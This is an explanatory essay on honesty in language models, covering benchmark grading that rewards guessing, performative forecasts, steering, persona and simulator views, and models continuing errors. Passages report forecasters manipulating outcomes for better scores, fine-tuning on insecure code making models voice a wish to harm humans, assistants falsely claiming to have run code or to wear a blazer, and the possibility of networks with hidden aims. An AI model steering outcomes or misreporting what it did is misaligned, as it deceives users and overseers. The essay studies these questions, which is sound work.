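Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, so the theorem about base models cannot explain why finished assistants still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

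"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a helpful reply that contains false statements.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of them correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

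One remedy is to subtract a penalty L for each wrong answer. A model with a probability c of being right then expects c − L(1 − c) from answering and zero from abstaining, so it should answer only if

c > L/(1 + L)

This threshold, t, is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Giving a fraction t of a point for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive. Examiners have long used such schemes. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the scoring, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise.

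They tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives mean scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Unstated, no penalty | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
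| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy. The difference between the first two columns is the error rate, so the safeguard cut GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14% of all questions. It also lowered accuracy by seven points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The safeguard improved every model's score when the rubric was stated.

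Abstaining is pointless in the "stated, no penalty" column, so the researchers changed the safeguard there to make the model choose the better of its two answers. The improvement in that column therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little, not that abstaining does. The clearer evidence for stating the rubric is that models changed their behaviour when they knew the penalty. Without any safeguard, Grok 4's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 once the question mentioned the penalty. But the models still answered too often. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 and no safeguard, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

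A single threshold reveals only whether a model acts as if its confidence is above or below it. Varying the threshold would reveal more. Suppose an examiner draws t at random between 0 and 1, pays t for abstaining, and the model answers whenever t is below some cut-off r. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score is

ry + (1 − r²)/2 = ½ + ½[y − (y − r)²]

The expression in square brackets is the Brier-score reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which is highest on average when r is the true chance of being right. Open rubrics with many thresholds would therefore restore a strictly proper score, now applied to the model's decision whether to answer.

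The claim that better tests would produce better assistants is still a conjecture. The experiment shows which scoring schemes would favour a safeguard, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy rankings influence what developers build. Users also seldom say how sure they want a model to be, and a model that abstains correctly at a stated 75% confidence threshold might still guess too readily in ordinary conversation.

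Models differ greatly in how readily they guess. One way to measure this is to take the questions a model fails to answer correctly and find the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, this share was about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. In the table above, it works out to over 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and about half for Claude Opus 4.5 when the scoring is unstated. A low share doesn't make a model knowledgeable, since one that always abstained would score 0%. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was nearly as accurate as o4-mini, so a model can abstain on most of the questions it can't answer correctly and lose little accuracy.

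## When a model's predictions affect what it predicts

Strict propriety assumes that a forecast doesn't change the probabilities of the outcomes it predicts. In the inequality S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q), the distribution of outcomes Q stays the same whatever forecast P the forecaster reports. This is reasonable for rain but less so for a bank run, because depositors who read that a run is likely may withdraw their money and start one. A forecast that changes the chance of its own outcome is called a performative prediction. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy explicitly stated the assumption that Q is fixed in 1956, and that most work on scoring rules still makes it.

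### Forecasts that make themselves true

Let f(p) be the actual probability of a bank run after a newspaper publishes a forecast of p. Oesterheld and colleagues treat the forecast as honest if f(p) = p, so that the forecaster still believes it after publishing it. They call such a forecast a fixed point, and there can be more than one.

Suppose the announcement confirms itself at 50% and at 90%. If the paper prints 50%, enough depositors take fright to make the chance of a run 50%, and if it prints 90%, the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are honest, but their expected log losses differ:

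- at 50%: −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693 nats
- at 90%: −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats

The divergence is zero in both cases, so the whole loss is entropy. A weather forecaster can't change the entropy of the weather, but this forecaster can choose between two levels of entropy. Log loss is lower for whichever forecast makes the outcome easier to predict, regardless of how it affects the depositors. A self-confirming forecast of 10% would also have a loss of 0.325.

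The best-scoring forecast may not be honest. Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the real chance of a run f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so the real chance rises by half a percentage point for every point in the announcement. The only honest forecast is then 60%, where the announced and real chances are equal.

| Announced chance | Resulting chance | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
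| 70% | 65% | 0.653 |
| 82% | 71% | 0.638 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.655 |

The forecaster gets her best expected score by announcing about 82%, although she knows that the chance will then be only 71%. The exaggeration makes her forecast less accurate, but her expected score still improves because a run becomes more certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with a single honest forecast in which another forecast has a better expected score. They also show that if f, the function that maps forecasts to outcome probabilities, is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

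The more the forecast influences the outcome, the further it can be from the truth. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the gap between the announced and real probabilities is at most half the slope of f. If the real chance moves by a fifth of a point for every point announced, the forecast can be wrong by up to ten percentage points. In simulations, the worst cases reached the half-slope limit for slopes up to 0.5.

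With two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the gap as small as one likes, but only by penalizing errors near some probabilities enormously more than errors near others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small with three or more outcomes.

Their more practical solution keeps the scoring rule but changes how the forecaster arrives at her forecast. She repeatedly fits it to the outcomes that followed her previous forecast, treating those outcomes as fixed. In the example above, an initial forecast of 82% leads to 71%, then 65.5%, then about 63%, and eventually 60%. No step rewards her for influencing the outcome. If there are several honest forecasts, the one she reaches depends on where she starts, and she has no incentive to pick the one that makes the outcome most predictable.

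### Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the extra care lowers the risk from 90% to 20%, so a forecast above 70% makes the risk 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. A forecaster who maximised her score would predict exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care, and these patients would go without it.

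One remedy is to ask for a forecast for each possible action. "90% without extra care, 20% with it" is correct whatever the hospital does. Boeken and colleagues show that, if we know only which things can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition placed on the forecast, here whether patients receive extra care, blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. If the forecast could also harm patients by frightening them, conditioning on extra care would not be enough to guarantee a correct forecast.

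Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may have a reason not to give it. In an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), a manager will choose whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. The real chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the manager chooses the first project, and her expected log loss is 0.693. If she instead gives the first project 20% and the second 25%, the manager chooses the second, and her expected loss falls to 0.562. The first project never goes ahead, so nobody can test her false forecast.

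Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual proper scoring rules can't guarantee correct conditional forecasts in general, even for the action taken. One of their two solutions works when the manager can put a value on every result. She pays the forecaster according to the value of the result, plus a proper score too small to outweigh the difference in value between any two projects. The forecaster then wants the better project to go ahead and has a reason to forecast its result accurately.

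Their other solution is to score only the divergence. This removes the entropy from the loss, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable. The two self-confirming bank forecasts, 50% and 90%, would both score zero. But the manager doesn't know the true distribution and can't calculate the divergence from a single outcome. She can estimate it from repeated outcomes under the same forecast, and with the Brier score she needs at least two outcomes for each action. That may be possible with hospital patients, but not with a particular bank, which fails only once.

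Hudson's solution is to make forecasters compete. Each receives an ordinary proper score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, making the outcome more predictable raises both ordinary scores equally, so neither gains. Suppose both gave the better project only 20% in the example above. These false forecasts are not stable, because one forecaster could switch to the honest 50%, which would make the manager choose that project, and would then beat her rival by 0.22 nats on average.

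Hudson proves that honest reporting by all forecasters is an equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing her report alone. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker chooses the best action. Among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve the result. The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. The main result gives them only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the decision-maker doesn't take.

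He also trained small networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training signal included the effect of each forecast on the decision. Ordinary training made the networks accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all eight, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. Zero-sum training avoided both problems. It also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, and one version did so faster than training that only removed the incentive to manipulate. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how competition would work between large models with different information.

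### Why a fixed text gives no reward for steering

A language model in pretraining can't affect what it predicts. The documents already exist, so giving "rain" a probability of 90% doesn't change the next word on the page. The model also reads the document's real preceding tokens, whatever it predicted for them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post about the incentives in language-model training, calls this training objective consequence-blind.

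In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in which one token makes the next easier to predict. For a version with numbers, suppose half of all texts continue with A and half with B. After A, the next token is always the same, but after B it is equally likely to be any of four. The table compares an honest forecast with one that exaggerates the chance of A. Both give the correct probabilities for the second token.

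| Forecast for A | Loss over both tokens, existing text | Loss over both tokens, text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| 90% | 1.897 | 0.464 |

On existing text, overstating the probability of A only makes the forecast worse, because B still follows half the time. If the model were instead scored on text sampled from its own forecasts, it could lower its loss by writing A more often. Pretraining uses the loss in the middle column. Post-training by reward removes the protection against exaggeration, because an early word can increase the reward through its effect on later ones.

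### Looking ahead and preparing ahead

A predictor is myopic if it makes each prediction as good as possible, without shaping it to make later ones easier (steering). People also use "myopic" for a model that never takes later tokens into account, or that does no computation to prepare for them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that pretraining rewards both looking ahead and preparing for later tokens, but not steering. Some proposals for using language models safely as forecasters rely on the model not steering.

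Looking ahead helps even with the next word. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* points out that someone who answers "An astronomer" when asked who studies the stars must have the noun in mind before choosing "An" over "A". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it ended with "habit".

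Results for openly available models are more mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in rhymes and answers across 23 of them. By contrast, in *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the models' internal activity at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used this information to produce the rhyme. The other models continued to depend on the word they had to rhyme with, so a model can contain information about a later word without using it to plan.

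The planning that researchers do find usually doesn't reach far ahead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that larger Qwen-3 models were better at anticipating a word such as "accountant" and choosing "an" to fit it, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict later tokens from a model's internal activity as it reasoned in writing. The five best guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two steps, and accuracy generally fell after that.

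Preparing for later tokens is different because it may use computation that could have improved the current prediction. In a transformer, the computation at one token can use the results from earlier tokens, so training also adjusts the earlier computations to help with later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this preparation "pre-caching". The alternative they consider is "breadcrumbs", in which the computation that best predicts the current token also happens to be useful later.

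To find out which matters more, they trained some models so that the loss on a later token could not adjust the computation at earlier ones. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained this way had a log loss of 3.40, compared with 3.28 under normal training. A model that could not use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of context did not depend on deliberate preparation. Preparing for later tokens also did little harm to the normal model's current prediction. A model that read the normal model's earlier computations but used all of its own for the current prediction had a loss only 0.02 lower. But preparation became more important in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested.

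*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much larger effect in tiny models trained on children's stories, where blocking preparation for later tokens raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Part of the difference may arise because Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the part of the network that reads earlier results, while Rofin and colleagues seem to have blocked that too. In Gemma 2, a larger model, Rofin and colleagues found that the internal features most useful for predicting several tokens ahead tended not to be the ones that specifically served later computations. Much of the model's apparent foresight therefore looks like breadcrumbs, meaning features computed to predict the next token that also happen to help predict later ones.

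None of this rewards misreporting. The expected loss at each token is still lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. A network with limited capacity may predict one token slightly worse because it uses some of that capacity to predict another, but this trade-off would disappear with unlimited capacity.

A model might still learn to steer outcomes without any reward for it. Hudson lists ways this could happen even if developers never train on a forecast's effects. For example, a network might learn to search for forecasts with good expected scores. This would work well on historical data, where the search could find nothing better than the truth. But the same search could lead to manipulation once the network's forecasts affected outcomes.

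### When a model reads its own writing

The assumption first fails when a model generates text, because its own tokens become the context for its later predictions. After a few hundred tokens, that context may be unlike anything in the training text.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measure the resulting drift by comparing the model's average entropy per token as it writes with its average log loss per token on human text. They call a model "entropy calibrated" if the two averages are equal. A perfect model is entropy calibrated because its writing has the same distribution as the human text. But this is a weak test of quality, since a model that gave every token the same probability would also pass.

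One study tested 19 base models with up to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text and continued it. Log loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on. When the models wrote their own continuations, their entropy kept rising, which earlier work had linked to more mistakes and less coherence. In theory, even a model that diverges only slightly from human text can drift by an amount that grows with the square root of the text's length.

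Larger models were hardly better calibrated on ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues fitted the calibration error as a power of model size, with exponents of about −0.05 for the articles and stories and −0.3 for the programs. Cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data with an exponent of −0.1, and about two thousand times as much with −0.3.

The proposed explanation uses the same Good-Turing reasoning as the birthday theorem. If a model generates an item that appeared only once in training, it can't reliably predict what comes next, and the text may go wrong from there. Prose has so many rare items that their total probability falls very slowly as the training text grows. Program code has fewer of them. A simple model based on this idea predicted exponents close to the measured ones, although three datasets are too few to confirm it.

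In practice, assistants write long, coherent answers because developers change the distribution, for example by excluding unlikely tokens or lowering the temperature. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures reduced the excess entropy but raised the log loss on human text. The model is less likely to produce rare tokens that would derail it, but it also gives too little probability to the rare tokens that people use. Instruction tuning also reduced entropy and raised log loss, and some of the largest tuned models had too little entropy.

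This trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that one could correct the entropy without increasing the log loss by lowering the probability of tokens that would leave the model very uncertain about what follows. The method is impractical because it needs an accurate predictor of that future uncertainty for every token and position. It favours tokens with predictable continuations only as far as this improves the forecast of human text, so it differs from the steering that pretraining doesn't reward. A token that people often use would keep its probability even if the model were uncertain about what comes after it.

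### When the output reaches other people

Once people publish what models write and developers train new models on it, the training text is no longer independent of the models. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* expects this to become more common and considers the consequences unclear, but it reports no measurements. One concern it raises is that a model may recognise generated text and start predicting what a language model would write, so its predictions would be partly about itself.

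The text can change even without such recognition. Suppose 60% of human writers give one answer to a question and 40% give another. A model learns these frequencies, but users run it with greedy decoding, so it always gives the more common answer. If half of the next training text comes from people and half from this model, the split becomes 80% to 20%. A new model trained on that text will be perfectly calibrated on it. If users run the new model in the same way, the split will stay the same. The entropy of the answer has fallen from 0.673 to 0.500 nats, although no training run rewarded any model for making text more predictable. If users had sampled at the training temperature, the original split would have survived.

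People also act on models' predictions. Hudson's examples are forecasts of inflation, which can alter spending, and of crime, which can alter where police patrol. If developers never update a model after releasing it, its influence can make its forecasts wrong but can't earn it a reward. The incentive to influence outcomes returns if developers choose between models by their results. Suppose a company tries two forecasting models in similar towns, each with one vulnerable bank. One model gives a 50% chance of a run and the other gives 90%, and each number matches the real chance after the forecast is published. Over many such trials both models would be calibrated, but the one that gave 90% would have less than half the log loss, so the company would keep it.

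## The simulator view: whether the model or the character is honest

A base model will write lies when it continues a swindler's letter and mostly truths when it continues a surveyor's report. The same network, trained with the same scoring rule, produces both. So when we ask whether a language model is honest, we have to say whether we mean the network or the speaker in its text.

### The rule and the speakers

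In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling such models "simulators". On this view, the ideal result of pretraining is a general rule for continuing text. Repeatedly drawing tokens from the model's forecasts applies this rule, as a physics simulation applies its laws to one moment after another. The people who appear in the resulting text can have beliefs and plans that don't belong to the rule. janus compares this to a student getting an exam question wrong. The mistake reflects the student's ability, not a flaw in the laws of physics, although those laws governed every movement of the pen. Likewise, a wrong answer from a base model reflects the ability of the speaker in the text, and another prompt may produce a speaker who gets it right.

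janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model trained only to predict can produce characters with any goals. These characters can pursue their goals with any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. The name adapts an older idea in AI safety, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

The thesis matters for honesty because some characters want to deceive. To forecast the next line of a swindler's letter, a model has to estimate what the victim already believes and which story would win the victim's trust. As the forecasts improve, the letters sampled from them become more convincing. The forecasts are still honest in the sense that a weather forecaster's can be. The text can be full of lies even if the model has no incentive to deceive the reader, because a model that made the swindler more candid than real swindlers are would have a higher log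 loss.

### Careful and careless writers

The same thing happens with ordinary mistakes. Suppose 80% of the texts on some subject come from careful writers, who get 2% of their statements wrong, and 20% come from careless writers, who get half of theirs wrong. Before reading anything, a good forecaster puts the chance that the first statement is false at

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.116

If the first statement does turn out to be false, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the writer is careless:

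(0.2 × 0.5) / 0.116 = 0.86

The chance that the next statement is also false is then 0.86 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.02, or about 43%. The table shows the same calculation for other beginnings.

| Statements so far | Probability that the writer is careless | Chance that the next statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 11.6% |
| One true | 0.11 | 7.4% |
| One false | 0.86 | 43.4% |
| Two false | 0.99 | 49.7% |
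| One false, then five true | 0.18 | 10.5% |

Making these updates lowers a model's expected log loss. After one false statement, a forecast of 43.4% that the next statement is false has an expected loss of 0.68 nats. The expected loss would be 1.00 nats if the forecast stayed at 11.6%, and 1.71 nats if the model wrote like a careful author, with a 2% chance of error.

Only a model that can recognise the first statement as false can make this improvement. A model that can't tell truth from falsehood will stay at 11.6%, so its samples will contain fewer falsehoods than the better model's.

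The error can also come from a program that samples at random, which will sometimes draw an unlikely token and complete a false sentence. The model then conditions on that sentence as evidence about the writer. But the example assumes that one person writes the whole text and never corrects it. Many real documents contain corrections and replies, so after a false statement the best forecast may be that somebody will point it out.

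### Models that continue mistakes

If models behave like the forecaster in this example, errors in a text should make them less accurate even at tasks they can do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model looked up a word and added its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. An answer counted as right if the model had correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't by itself make later answers wrong.

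Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers drew the words afresh for each turn, so the models can't just have been repeating one wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because the models are trained to predict the most likely continuation, which is also the explanation in the two-writer example. Some of these models were instruction-tuned, so post-training doesn't necessarily remove the effect.

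The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reinforcement learning had trained to reason in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reward may have trained them to favor correct answers over likely ones. They may also have ignored the history, since their written reasoning didn't refer to it. Deleting the history helped the other models too.

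Reasoning gave less protection in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where 11 reasoning models received hard problems together with wrong solutions and instructions to check them. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a single wrong solution cut the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 hardly changed, from 89% to 88%. Even when the prompt told the models that the solution was wrong, they generally did worse than they did without it.

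That last result is hard to explain as an inference about the writer, because a reader who sees a solution marked wrong would expect a better one to follow. Copying is a more likely cause. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions to a number puzzle step by step and found that the new attempts resembled the wrong ones in structure. Copying also seems important in *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026). When a conversation already contained a wrong answer, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed 38% worse in mathematics and 40% worse in coding, and models often repeated the answer they had seen. This happened even with wrong answers picked at random. Rewarding smaller models for right answers in conversations seeded with errors made them much better at recovering.

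The evidence from computer code is similarly mixed. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) found that models were 7 to 200 times as likely to make a given type of error if the preceding code contained that type of error. A model could produce this pattern by copying the earlier error or by inferring that the programmer is careless. But many of the models' errors followed code without such errors.

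Models don't always continue an error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted a mistake into reasoning that had led to a right answer and made the model continue from there. About 28% of the continuations carried the mistake through to a wrong answer, 27% corrected it, and 45% reached the right answer without mentioning it.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, looked for signs that a model infers the writer of a text. They proposed that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style, which let a model treat them as one "truthful persona". They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on factually unrelated ones. People judged 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced the figure to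 7%.

Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may arise because "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that a model can learn to write as an unreliable speaker is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general truthful persona.

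Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on sums by four invented writers. In one version, two writers were usually right about every operation and the other two were usually wrong. In another, each writer was right about different operations. In the first version, where knowing the writer's general reliability helped with every sum, the models' internal activity showed more clearly whether the next answer would be right.

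Other researchers have compared models' behaviour with Bayes' rule. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the adoption of a persona as a change in odds with each example in the prompt, but assumes the evidence builds up more slowly than it would for an ideal reasoner. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model with an ordinary prompt at first gives low probability to text written in character, then adjusts over several dozen tokens. It calls the Bayesian interpretation speculative. A falling loss alone can't show whether the model has inferred who is speaking or gradually adjusted to the speaker's vocabulary.

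### Whether "simulation" adds anything to "prediction"

The two-writer calculation uses only conditional probabilities and doesn't require a model to simulate anyone. A model can't predict some text well by imitating the writer, because the prediction requires abilities the writer lacked. Suppose a web page lists the products of large prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The writer chose the primes and multiplied them, but a model that reads the product first would have to factor it, which is much harder.

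Defenders of the simulator view reply that it describes the text a program generates and does not claim that the network contains a working copy of the writer's mind. This answers the objection but makes the view more modest. Everything it implies about honesty follows from saying that a base model forecasts text by many possible speakers and that a program samples from the forecast. The simulator vocabulary is still useful for discouraging people from treating a base model as one person with one set of opinions.

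A more serious difficulty is that the simulator view assumes training has produced the pure predictor janus describes, a network that has fully taken on the objective. But networks with the same loss can differ on unusual prompts, as the artificial-language experiment showed, and one of them could in principle have aims of its own that ordinary text never reveals.

### Who makes the assertion

A sentence that nobody asserts can be true or false but not honest or dishonest. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad. The sentence is true, but the ants haven't asserted it.

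A base model's text may be closer than a chatbot's to the ants' trail. Williams and Bayne cite Butlin and Viebahn's argument that a base model's outputs may only have the function of being probable, whereas suitable fine-tuning can give a model's outputs the function of being true or informative. Chatbots also behave rather like people who make assertions, in that they defend what they have written, give reasons and withdraw claims that turn out to be unsupported. Users treat chatbots' answers as assertions, and worry about a false sentence in an answer but not in a story they asked for.

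Some doubt that chatbots can assert anything, because they may not understand their sentences, hold beliefs, form intentions or keep track of what their listeners think. Butlin and Viebahn add that a speaker must have something to lose. They describe a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but losing credibility isn't bad for it, so they deny that it asserts anything. They think current chatbots don't assert anything either, for the same reason.

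*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the objection that assertion requires deciding whether to say what one believes. It replies that we could call a model's output "quasi-assertion" and still ask whether it communicates as human speech does. This reply may be enough for a theory of communication, but it doesn't help with honesty, which depends on the speaker's beliefs whatever we call the output.

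If the network isn't the speaker, the speaker might be the company that runs it. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares a talking machine to a girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne object that a general chatbot usually has no equivalent of the father, because nobody decided on the particular answer or endorsed it in advance. The comparison fits better when an organisation adopts a program's statements as its own, as when a police department uses a program to issue traffic fines.

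The character might also be what is honest or dishonest. Murray Shanahan and others describe chatbots as engaged in role play, and the philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that users engage in a kind of make-believe in which the chatbot is a fictional person who can assert things. On such accounts, the chatbot's character can lie in the same sense as a character in a novel. Williams and Bayne reply that, on Mallory's account, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop, although its internal workings are much closer to a speaker's than a calculator's are. Make-believe also fits some uses badly, since someone who asks about the safe dose of a medicine is not pretending to get an answer.

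The two-writer example shows a further difficulty in assessing the character's honesty. After the first false statement, the model's forecast combines a careless writer (weight 0.86) and a careful one (weight 0.14). If we add a liar as a third possibility, the next false sentence could be an honest mistake or a deliberate lie, and the words might be exactly the same. Sampling does not select one of these writers before producing the sentence. Later sentences may make one of them more likely, but until then there may be no fact about whether the character lied.

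Williams and Bayne favour a middle position on whether chatbots make assertions. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day has only part of what assertion requires, and they call such utterances "proto-assertions". They place chatbots' utterances in the same broad category, partly because some experiments have found internal signals that track whether a statement is true and affect what the model does. If assertion comes in degrees, honesty presumably does too. But we would still need to know whether a given signal represents what the character believes or what the network has learned about the world, because a network that simulates a flat-earther must also represent what flat-earthers believe.

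### The assistant as a character

The idea of a character applies more clearly to assistants, because post-training makes the same speaker appear in nearly every conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to produce many characters in pretraining, and that post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, a chatbot's user is mostly talking to that character.

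The evidence for the persona account includes a surprising effect of training on computer code. Models that learned to write insecure code for people who hadn't asked for it also began to express a wish to harm humans. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The persona account explains this the same way it explains the two-writer example. Somebody who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, while somebody who inserts them on request may just be following instructions. On this account, training changes the character according to what each response implies about the person who would give it.

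Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) confidential. The developer could train it to say either that it doesn't know the instructions or that it can't disclose them. Both answers protect the instructions, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the lie would produce a character more willing to lie elsewhere, so they recommend the second answer.

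Some of an assistant's false statements seem to carry over from human characters. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending business that told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They also cite reports that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A human shopkeeper or programmer could say such things truthfully, so they are plausible forecasts of what a helpful speaker would write. They are false when an AI says them, and it is unclear whether the character "believes" them.

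Post-training by reward doesn't have to preserve the forecaster behind the character. Developers sometimes add a penalty for moving away from the base model. If P(y) is the base model's probability of a response y, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best new distribution is proportional to

P(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the exponential in place of the likelihood, so such training can resemble updating on new evidence about the speaker. The resemblance depends on β. Suppose the reward for each of the two writers is the logarithm of that writer's chance of making a true statement. With β = 1, the odds in favour of the careful writer rise from 4 to 1 to about 8 to 1, as they would after one true statement. With β = 0.1, they rise to more than 3,000 to 1, as if the model had counted that statement ten times. Without the penalty, the result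 has no such link to the base model's forecasts.

Experiments confirm that assistants are no longer pure predictors. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss, in which heads would lead to a harmless probability problem and tails to a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, its base model usually put the chances near 50%. A forecaster should give a coin toss even odds, so the Assistant's preferences had distorted its forecast of the user's message.

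Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent wearing the character as a mask, which some people picture as a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism switches between characters to get more reward. Outside the chat format, assistants usually continue text much as base models do, which is evidence against the strongest version of the mask view. However, the coin-toss results show that training had changed more than the text the model writes as the Assistant.

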